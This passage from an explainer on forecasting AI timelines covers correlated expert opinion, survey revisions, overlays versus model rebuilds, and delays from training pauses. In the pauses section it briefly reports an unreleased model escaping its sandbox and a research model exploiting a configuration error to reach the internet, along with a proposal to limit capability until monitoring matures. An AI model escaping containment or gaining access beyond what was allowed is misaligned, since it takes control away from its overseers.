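Most groups of experts fall between those two cases, because they share some evidence and hold some of their own. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they make unrelated mistakes and 1 if they always make the same one. Then n equally reliable sources are worth

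effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If n sources each have an error variance of v, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. When r is positive, a smaller number of independent sources, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), would give the same variance.

| Correlation between errors | 4 sources | 20 sources | Unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
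| 0 | 4 | 20 | Unlimited |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Four sources with a correlation of 0.7 provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent sources, and adding more with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

The forecaster then updates with

new log-odds = old log-odds + effective number of sources × average change in the experts' log-odds,

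where she has already removed from each expert's change whatever the overlay contains. The formula is exact if the errors follow bell curves of equal size and every pair has the same correlation, and a reasonable approximation otherwise. For example, four experts might each have a leftover factor of 1.3 after she divides out the survey. Treating them as independent would move her from 77% to 91%. With a correlation of 0.7, she moves to 82%, barely further than the 81% that one such expert would justify.

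Choosing r is the hard part. It depends on the experts' errors, so two experts who agree because both are right don't raise it. A forecaster can measure r only on questions that have already resolved, so for a distant milestone she has to judge it from what the experts read, whom they talk to and which models they use.

### Many revisions after one report

November 2026 was an unusually clear case of shared evidence. METR published its report on Anthropic on November 5, and Lifland and colleagues published their revision five days later. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gave three days of talks on the situation, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warned that some evidence, taken at face value, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes these people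 as part of a small world.

A forecaster who has already entered METR's estimate as a measurement should adjust very little for these revisions. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the report, so most of the people who revised couldn't check it. If the redacted data don't support METR's conclusion, their revisions are all wrong for the same reason. The wider field has a similar problem, since Naam notes that other well-known charts of a coming AI takeoff often use the same METR data.

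Some of the revisions may also have been late. Thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many looked like corrections of an earlier failure to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. A forecaster who took those statements seriously at the time has already counted the evidence behind someone else's late revision. Thezvi thought the change was in the right direction but worried that some people were going too far, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

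Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then grew uncomfortable with his position. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues, unlike the other revisions, that the report measures how far AI is automating AI research but doesn't show that automated research leads quickly to AI that beats top experts at everything. People with long timelines mostly dispute that second step. They might expect data collection in other fields to take a long time, for example. Tadepalli also thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the speed-up.

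His argument uses the same report, so it isn't independent evidence about Anthropic's pace. But the forecaster can use it to decide which part of her forecast the report should change. She can use METR's estimate in full in an overlay for the Automated Coder, but should make a smaller adjustment for a milestone well beyond automated AI research.

### Revisions by a fixed panel

Asking the same people the same question twice gives the clearest evidence of how expert opinion has changed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. This wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and repeated a question from the first wave, about nine months earlier.

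The question asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The comparison covers only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | First wave | Eighth wave | Change |
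|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, but they had started lower and were still slightly below them at the end. Much of the superforecasters' change brought them closer to the view experts already held, so that part is not new evidence for a forecaster whose base already matched that view.

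The date of the panel's information matters too. Panelists predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The next wave will probably show higher expectations partly because of that result. If a forecaster's overlay already includes the measurement, adding the panel's reaction to it would count the same evidence twice.

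### Why published dates can move in opposite directions

The AI Futures forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Metaculus users revised theirs differently. The table shows the Metaculus median dates for two questions, one about "weakly general" AI and one about the more demanding "general" AI.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | April 2027 | |
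| October 30, 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved later by ten months, while the date for general AI moved earlier by eight. Both questions are on the same site and attract similar numbers of forecasters, so someone who followed only one would have drawn the opposite conclusion from someone who followed only the other. Each date can depend on its question's hardest requirement, such as robotics in the general-AI question.

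Forecast dates can also move later just because time passes. In Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), users had put the chance at 25% before January 9, 2026, 50% before April 19, 2027, and 75% before June 5, 2030. Suppose the only news by late July 2026 was that no such system had appeared. About 36% of the probability would then lie on past dates. Removing it and rescaling the rest moves the median to about mid-2029, or a few months earlier if each quarter of the distribution has more probability near its start.

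The actual median in July was August 2028, 16 months later than it had been in August 2025. The old forecast implied a larger shift from the passage of time alone, so the revision was mild evidence that AI was coming sooner. A forecaster should therefore remove the time that has passed from a crowd's old distribution and compare the new date with the result, rather than with the old date.

Even this correction assumes that users keep their forecasts current. On October 26, 2026, Metaculus users collectively gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had appeared by September 23, more than a month earlier. Some had probably not returned to the question, which was written in 2020, and others may have thought that an existing system already qualified. A median that includes either group's forecasts is a poor measure of what people now expect.

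A change in who answers a survey can reverse the trend in its results. In a hypothetical panel, six engineers forecast 2032 and four economists forecast 2045, so the median is 2032. A year later, everyone's forecast is two years earlier, but only four engineers and six economists reply, so the median becomes 2043. This can happen in surveys that draw a new sample each time. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* discusses a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers that the survey's author repeated in 2022 with the same wording and the same definition of an expert. Only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016.

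The condition attached to a forecast is easy to overlook. The median LEAP expert forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. If we treat these medians as one person's beliefs, the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50% in about 2057. Suppose some doubters then decide that AGI will arrive before 2100, but after 2050, which raises the 80% to 90%. The conditional median moves later even though nobody thinks AGI less likely by any date, because only 40 of the 90 percentage points now fall before 2050.

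An early LEAP report listed 23% as the average expert's probability of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of panelists would later say that the world most resembled that scenario. The distinction matters because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate can still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. FRI corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

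### What a track record can tell

It seems natural to give more weight to experts who have been right before. The best test of this on AI risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

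Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
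| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. But the outcomes aren't independent, because the surprising speed at which language models improved affects all of them. With a correlation of 0.7, the four questions provide as much evidence as 1.3 independent questions, and the odds fall to about 4 to 1. A forecaster who trusted both groups equally at first should now give the experts' view about 79% of the weight on AI capabilities, rather than the 98% implied by the uncorrected odds.

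She shouldn't extend that weight to other subjects. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The median of everyone's forecasts improved on the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which supports pooling. But even the medians didn't beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, so she should check a pooled forecast of near-term capability against the trend line.

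The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so track records gave no guidance on extinction. A finding from the original study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), may explain why. People very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. As in the adversarial collaboration, near-term results therefore do little to settle the disagreement.

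Weighting by accuracy would hardly change a pooled estimate of extinction risk. If accuracy is unrelated to people's views, the weighted average has the same expected value as the unweighted one. It is also noisier because it depends on fewer people, so equal weights are the better default. Discussion didn't make the tournament's participants much more informative either. Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially moved the other in four months.

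A more recent comparison supports giving AI specialists more weight on capabilities. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions from several groups, and Todd's own, with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The developments these leaders expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

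A forecaster could use Todd's results to correct each group, but moving superforecasters' dates earlier to account for their 2022 errors might correct the same mistake twice. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel had already moved further than the experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Todd's results also cover a single period of fast progress, in which the forecasters who expected the most progress were bound to look best.

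### Three methods that agreed

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. One extrapolated time horizons, another extrapolated coding uplift, and the third used the leading AI developer's revenue. All three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had agreed "independently" and became somewhat more confident in the forecast.

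The revenue method links money to capability through the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, the leading developer's yearly revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or

revenue = revenue today × 10^(points gained / 15).

The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first achieves an Automated Coder, use the formula to find the matching index score, and then use the full model to calculate when AI will reach that score. Because the milestone is tied to an index score rather than a calendar date, slower data center construction or faster research by AI changes the predicted date.

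Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters don't expect that to last. Their median estimate for current growth is five to seven times a year. If the Automated Coder arrives when revenue is 30 times today's level, that takes 23 months at sixfold growth and 18 months at tenfold growth. If the required revenue is 60 times today's, sixfold growth takes 27 months. The forecasters point out that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and that it might not rise exponentially with capability. They allowed for these problems by intuition when choosing the numbers.

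The three methods share a great deal:

- They feed the same model. Each one sets how capable an Automated Coder must be, and the same equations and projections of compute and staff then turn that into a date. If compute grows more slowly than projected, all three dates are too early.
- They use the same scale of capability, with the same estimate of how fast AI is now climbing it (about 15 index points a year).
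- Anthropic features in all of them, through its models' time horizons, its staff surveys and its revenue growth.
- The same three people chose the parameters, and they discuss their views with each other.

The forecasters share this last concern, writing in a footnote that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing parameters. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo says he guessed his parameters without working out the dates. That rules out deliberate matching, but someone who already expects the Automated Coder in 2028 may find parameters that produce that date more plausible.

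The agreement adds little when the methods' errors are correlated. Suppose each method's date has an error with a standard deviation of 12 months. If the errors were independent, the average of three methods would have a standard deviation of 6.9 months. With a correlation of 0.7, the formula for correlated sources gives the three methods the weight of 1.25 independent ones, and the standard deviation of their average is 10.7 months. Agreement is also less surprising when errors are correlated. The gap between two methods has a standard deviation of 9.3 months, compared with 17 if they were independent, so the methods will often give similar dates even when all of them are wrong.

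The group combined the methods as a weighted mixture, giving uplift the most weight. A mixture draws some simulations from each method, so when three forecasts match, the combined forecast is about as wide as any one of them, and their agreement doesn't count as extra evidence. Kokotajlo added the extra confidence himself. He also noted that the pace multiplier gave a similar date, but the group's grading of *AI 2027* includes AI's contribution to software research, so it overlaps with the uplift method.

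In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the three, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group's November forecasts predicted much earlier dates, and several of the extrapolations behind them again gave similar dates, mostly between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Much of this new agreement depends on evidence about one company, Anthropic. One of the extrapolations extended Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it had automated, and the group also filtered its model's simulations to match METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up.

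## When an overlay stops being valid and the model must be rebuilt

An overlay works only while the model still reasonably describes how AI progress happens. A forecaster who never checks this can keep adjusting a forecast for months after its model has stopped being valid.

### Six conditions to check

| Condition | Sign that it has failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The signal lies within the range of the stored draws | Few draws come close to it, so the effective sample size is very low | Check the measurement and run more draws; if the model still can't produce the result, rebuild |
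| The bridge variable still leads to the outcome in the same way | It moved for a reason that is missing from the draws, or two bridge variables imply very different dates | Change the link by hand, and rebuild if the change lasts |
| The evidence is later than the information date | It was already public on that date | Drop it, or use only the part that is new |
| The measure means what it did | New tasks, scoring or definitions | Convert results using systems measured both ways, or stop using the series |
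| The forecast and the signal are conditional on the same things | One assumes full technical speed and the other includes pauses | Keep the technical forecast and add a separate forecast of delays |
| The overlays are small compared with the model's own uncertainty | The adjusted median lies outside the middle half of the base distribution | Rebuild |

Suppose a reliable study found a coding uplift of 9 in early 2027, well above the highest value in the ten invented draws. Running the model thousands of times might produce a few draws near 9, and their parameter values would help explain why the original ten were too low. If the draws near 9 all have an unusually short doubling time but are otherwise ordinary, the range for that parameter was probably too narrow, and refitting the parameter may be enough. If they combine extreme values for five unrelated parameters, the equations are more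 likely to be wrong.

The link between a bridge variable and the outcome is harder to check, because forecasters disagree about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that a forecaster may expect rapid benchmark progress and still expect human-level AI to come late, because she considers benchmarks a poor proxy for it. Epoch AI sees this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland's timelines and those of the startup Mechanize.

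The link can also differ between companies. METR's best guess was that most of Anthropic's recent speed-up came from using its own AI for research. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. If both are right, the same rise in a capability index is a weaker sign of further acceleration at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

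A forecaster can test whether the model's link between an input and the forecast date is plausible by changing that input and seeing how far the date moves. In one version of the model behind *AI 2027*, the first doubling of the time horizon took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings would therefore take less than 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, even before counting any help from AI. A milestone 16 doublings away would arrive after 37 months. If AI turned out to be one doubling further along, the milestone would arrive less than a month earlier, compared with 4.5 months earlier if every doubling took the same time. An overlay that takes its weights from such a model would barely change in response to new measurements of the time horizon.

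Pachocki has also proposed a measure whose values can change meaning. It is based on *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text. Lower values are better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. But companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which makes each one easier to predict. If a company split the same text into 20% more tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.91/1.2 = 0.76 and would appear to have made about 70% of the progress from GPT-4's score to 0.70.

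Forecasters need to check information dates again after every rebuild. If a forecaster added an overlay in May for a new time-horizon result, and the August base forecast includes that result, she has to remove the overlay.

The size check mainly protects against the combined effect of many small overlays. Each may look harmless, but together they can move the median to a date that was improbable under the model. By then the forecast depends more on the adjustments than on the model, and nobody has examined the adjustments as a whole.

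### Pauses and forecasts at full technical speed

On August 16, 2026, the AI Futures Project published its first forecasts explicitly conditional on full technical speed. Two days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026).

OpenAI paused training of its frontier models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause also covered the company's internal use of these models. Work resumed on October 1, but OpenAI didn't announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone relying on its announcements would have thought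 for three weeks that training was still on hold.

On September 28 OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) compares that model with GPT-6 Astra, which it treats as the predecessor.

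On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved early training from November to January, stopped the general release of new advanced models, and now requires a 14-day wait before newly trained AI can help with research on future models.

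These pauses leave the technical forecast unchanged, so a forecaster who wants to know when the Automated Coder will really arrive needs a second step:

actual date = date at full technical speed + delay.

She keeps the stored draws and adds a delay to each one, taken from a separate distribution. Suppose she gives a 60% chance of no significant delay, 25% to a delay of one year and 15% to three years. (These are invented figures.) In the ten draws, the Automated Coder arrives in 2027 twice, in 2028 three times, in 2029 twice, and in 2031, 2033 and 2041 once each. Adding the delays gives:

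| When the Automated Coder arrives | At full technical speed | With delays |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 70% | 54.5% |
| From January 2030 to the end of 2034 | 20% | 34% |
| In 2035 or later, or never | 10% | 11.5% |

A new benchmark result changes the dates in the draws, and a new law changes the delays. Other people can replace the dates or the delays with their own view.

This calculation treats delays as equally likely in every draw, but fast progress may cause more incidents and therefore more pauses. Suppose the probability of the three-year delay doubles to 30% in draws where the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive in 2027 or 2028, and drops to zero in the others. The average delay stays the same, but the chance of arrival before 2030 falls from 54.5% to 50%.

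### How much a pause delays the milestone

A six-week pause rarely delays the Automated Coder milestone by six weeks. The milestone depends on what a leading company's own staff can use, so withholding a product from the public may not delay it at all. Withholding the product does delay evidence, since outside researchers can't test an unreleased model. OpenAI's September pause was different because it also stopped internal use.

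Competition can also shorten the delay caused by a pause. If the leading company pauses for six weeks and a rival two weeks behind keeps going, the first Automated Coder arrives only two weeks later. Even if every company lost six weeks, only about 2.3 percentage points of probability would move past January 2030 in the running example, where 20% is spread evenly over 2029.

The effect of Anthropic's 14-day wait grows. If the extra speed from AI doubles every five months, as Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August, a model two weeks out of date provides about 6% less of that extra speed. If it doubled every month, the loss would be 27%. A forecaster who estimated the wait's effect today and kept it constant would therefore underestimate it in the period when it mattered most.

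Pauses also affect the signals that go into the technical forecast. Suppose a company's time horizon grows by 0.6 doublings in a 92-day quarter in which training stopped for 11 days. If no progress happened on those days, growth at full speed would have been 0.6 × 92/81 = 0.68 doublings. Metaculus users, however, predict when a system will actually appear, including any pauses they expect, so the forecaster should compare their dates with the delayed forecast.

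The reason for a pause can still be evidence about the technology. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity. The evidence about Astra is a capability signal and belongs in the technical forecast. Anthropic's delay provides less evidence of this kind because Amodei said no specific incident or concern had caused it (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

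A separate delay distribution would no longer be enough if companies agreed to stop at a particular level of capability. Pachocki proposed this on November 22. Developers would commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), but there was no agreement between companies at the time. Under such a rule,

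delay = date the monitoring milestone is met − date AI reaches the limit,

or zero if monitoring is ready first. If AI reached the limit in mid-2027 and monitoring was ready at the start of 2029, the delay would be 18 months. With slower technical progress, it would be shorter. The forecaster would have to model monitoring and capability together. A cap on computing power would also call for a new model run, and the August version of the AI Futures Model can already handle one, because it simulates the leading company's training runs explicitly.

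### Why fitted relationships break

The *Lucas critique* is a general explanation for failures like these. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships fitted to past data can break down when policy changes, because people change their behavior in response.

The usual example is inflation and unemployment. In older data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might have concluded that it could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the relationship depended partly on inflation being unexpected. Once workers and companies expected higher inflation, they included it in wages and prices, and unemployment rose again. More accurate inflation data would not have corrected forecasts made with the old equation.

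Pachocki's limits could cause the same problem. Companies can make a model more capable by training it further after they measure its perplexity. If crossing a perplexity limit forced them to stop, they would have a strong reason to put more effort into that later training. Forecasts based on the old relationship between perplexity and capability would then underestimate how capable new models were.

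A relationship can also break without any change in policy. The AI Futures forecasters used recent progress to estimate how much effective compute it takes to double the time horizon. Until August 2026, they calculated this as if humans alone had produced that progress. As AI began to speed up research, effective compute grew faster than the human-only calculation implied, so each doubling required more of it than they had assumed. Keeping the old approximation would have made them forecast the Automated Coder too early.

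### Intercept corrections

Forecasters often can't rebuild a model as soon as something breaks. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied a common stopgap, the *intercept correction*. If a model's recent forecasts have all been too low, the forecaster adds the recent error to the next forecasts, without needing to know what went wrong.

The correction has a cost. Suppose a forecast normally has random errors with a standard deviation of σ, and that after a break it is also too low by δ every time. Without a correction, its average squared error is δ² + σ². Adding the latest error removes δ, but it also brings the random part of that error into the new forecast, so the average squared error becomes 2σ². If the forecaster adds the average of the last k errors instead, it is σ²(1 + 1/k). With σ equal to 1, the typical error (the square root of these figures) is:

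| Size of the break (δ) | No correction | Add the latest error | Add the average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

Correcting for the latest error makes the forecast worse if the break is smaller than the usual random error. Averaging four errors is safer, but collecting them takes time. The last column also assumes all four came after the break. If only two did, the correction removes half of the break. With a break of 2, the typical error is 1.5, slightly worse than using the latest error alone.

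An intercept correction is an overlay that works for a lasting change in level but works badly for a change in growth rate. If a model predicts three doublings a year and the actual rate rises to four, its prediction will be half a doubling too low after six months. A forecaster who then adds half a doubling to every future prediction will still be two doublings too low two years later. The correction is useful while she finds out whether the rate has changed, but not for forecasting a milestone many years away.

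### What made the AI Futures Project rebuild

Most of the five-year shift in the December 2025 forecast came from changes to the model rather than from new evidence. The AI Futures Project estimated the size of each cause, using Lifland's median parameters:

| Cause | Approximate effect | Could an overlay have captured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years later | Yes |
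| Other changes to parameters | 0.4 years later | Partly |
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years later | No |
| Lower projections of compute and staff | 1 year later | Yes, if someone had updated the projections |
| Experiments also require compute | 1 year later | No |

The two-year item came partly from an assumption the forecasters hadn't noticed they were making. In the old equations, if AI made research twice as fast, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, but in reality each further gain is harder to find. The forecasters had also overestimated how much AI would help before the milestone, and a programming bug caused about half of that overestimate. Benchmark scores wouldn't have revealed any of these errors, and an overlay built on the old model would have kept them all.

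Lifland's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) follow a similar pattern. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his medians and his reasons for changing them. In 2022 he moved his median from 2060 to 2050 because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. But he moved it from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 partly because of corrections to the model, and to 2035 that November because of early results from the new model.

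The August 2026 rebuild had a different cause. The model's link between time horizons and the Automated Coder had always been uncertain, because the forecasters couldn't agree which time horizon corresponded to the milestone, or even whether any finite one did. They also disagreed strongly about how much the growth of time horizons would accelerate. More accurate measurements from METR would have settled neither question, so the forecasters added the uplift and revenue methods. In the same update, they also began to model retraining time.

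The main forecast moved only slightly earlier, but the model could now use company revenue and surveys of engineers as direct inputs, so forecasters no longer needed an overlay for them.

### How often to rebuild

The main argument for frequent rebuilds is that errors in overlays add up. Suppose a forecaster makes one overlay a month and typically misjudges its effect on the predicted date by a month. After eight overlays, the combined error is typically 2.8 months if the mistakes are unrelated, but eight months if they all have the same cause, such as too much trust in one company's surveys. A rebuild from the original data removes these errors. It also forces someone to replace old inputs that nobody has checked recently.

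Frequent rebuilding makes it harder to tell why a forecast changed. After the December 2025 rebuild, several newspapers compared the year the group had once considered most likely with a median from the new model. Some also mistook Lifland's results, which the website displayed by default, for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Rebuilding can also introduce mistakes. On January 8, the group corrected an error that had affected the new model's published dates.

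Forecasters can make a rebuild easier to follow by running the old model on the new data before they switch. Suppose the old forecast was January 2030, the old model with new data gives September 2029, and the new model gives June 2031. The new data moved the date four months earlier, and the rebuild moved it 21 months later. Publishing only the net 17-month delay would hide the evidence of faster AI progress.

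Noise is a more serious problem, because data from a few months can't reveal the right structure. Compare a trend in which every doubling takes 4.5 months with the *AI 2027* version in which each takes 10% less time than the last:

| | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings after one year | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Doublings after two years | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Time to complete 16 doublings | 72 months | 37 months |

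After one year the trends differ by about a quarter of a doubling, which is half the measurement error in the Kalman filter example. A group that chose between them every three months might switch back and forth because of noise, moving the milestone by almost three years each time. Kokotajlo found a similar sensitivity in December 2025, when replacing his accelerating trend with a constant one moved his Automated Coder date five years later, to 2034.

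A reasonable compromise is to update inputs and well-measured parameters often, and to change the equations only when there is a clear reason.

### Deciding in advance what triggers a rebuild

As with conditional forecasts, a forecaster should choose her triggers when she publishes the base forecast. Otherwise she may rebuild only when she dislikes the new result. Kokotajlo did some of this in December 2025, when he wrote that a reliable trend in coding uplift would make him at least re-estimate his parameters, and might lead him to center the model on uplift instead of time horizons. Eight months later, the group made uplift its preferred method. He also said that AI revenue growth of at least fourfold in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less evidence for later ones.

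The thresholds below are judgments. No study has tested them, and another forecaster could reasonably choose stricter or looser ones.

| Trigger | Example threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement barely fits the draws | Effective sample size below 10%, after checking the measurement | Refit the parameters, then look for faults in the equations |
| A bridge variable keeps missing its predicted path | Outside the central 95% of draws twice in a row | Refit the parameters that control it |
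| Overlays have become too large | Adjusted median outside the middle half of the base distribution | Rebuild |
| Overlays keep going the same way | Six in a row | Check the growth rate |
| Bridge variables disagree | Implied dates more than 18 months apart | Review how each one leads to the outcome |
| The main measure stops working | No usable result for six months | Add another bridge variable |
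| Someone finds a mistake in the model | Fixing it moves the median by more than six months | Correct it immediately |
| A binding limit on capability or compute takes effect | Any limit that the leading company would reach before the milestone | Add the limit to the model |
| The model gets old | 12 months since the last full review | Review every input and equation |

Requiring two misses in a row prevents many false alarms. A forecaster who checks five bridge variables every quarter makes 20 checks a year. Even if the model is right, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will fall outside the central 95%. The chance of two consecutive misses on the same variable is only about 5% a year if the errors are independent, though it is higher if an error in one measurement carries over to the next. Similarly, if overlays are equally likely to move the date earlier or later, six in a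 row will move it in the same direction about 3% of the time.

By these thresholds, Anthropic's six-week delay does not justify a rebuild, but a binding version of Pachocki's limits would. If a rebuild is needed, the forecaster can keep using the latest overlay until the new model is ready, with a wider range, and state next to the forecast which condition has failed.

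## Testing whether the updates improve the forecast

An overlay can meet every condition for validity and still make a forecast less accurate. In the running example, a forecaster can't check this against an outcome until the first period ends in January 2030. Before then, she can score the near-term predictions her forecast implies and look for patterns in her revisions that a sound forecaster's revisions wouldn't show.

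### Scoring near-term predictions

The stored draws give many predictions that can be checked early. The Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028 in five of the ten invented draws, so the base forecast gives that a 50% chance. After a study measures coding uplift at 2.5, reweighting the draws lowers that chance to 26.5%. When 2028 ends, the forecaster can compare the two forecasts using the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), where lower is better. The base forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the Automated Coder has arrived, while the adjusted forecast scores 0.07 if it hasn't and 0.54 if it has.

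One outcome proves very little. Suppose the adjusted probability p is correct and differs from the base probability by d. For the average difference in Brier scores to reach twice its standard error, she needs about

16 × p(1 − p) / d²

independent questions. That is 56 questions for overlays as large as this one, and about 580 for overlays like the engineers' survey, which moved the forecast from 70% to 77%. Predictions of a number, such as the coding uplift six months ahead, are more useful because they show how far off each forecast was.

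She should also score a simple extrapolation of the current trend. An overlay can beat an outdated base forecast merely by catching up with a trend that anyone could have drawn, and the pooled forecasts in FRI's tournament didn't beat such extrapolations. *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts* (1988) uses a regression to compare what different forecasts contain. Here it would be

actual change = a + b × change the trend predicts + c × change the adjusted forecast predicts.

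If c is clearly above zero, the adjusted forecast contains something that the trend lacks, even if it is less accurate overall.

A forecaster can get results sooner by testing on past data. She takes an old base forecast, such as one from December 2025, applies her overlay rule to each month's signals, and scores the updated forecasts. This *back-test* is fair only if she uses the version of each signal available at the time. For February 2026, that means METR's time horizons before the March correction. She also has to fix the rule beforehand, for instance by choosing it on 2025 data and testing it on 2026 data. If she uses a language model to read the old news, its training data may already contain the outcomes.

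A forecast's measured error also depends on which version of the outcome it is scored against. In a survey of AI forecasts for 2025, the median prediction for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%. Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error.

### How well people forecast 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and surveys about AI, ran that survey around the end of 2024, asking 421 people what AI would achieve in 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

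| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
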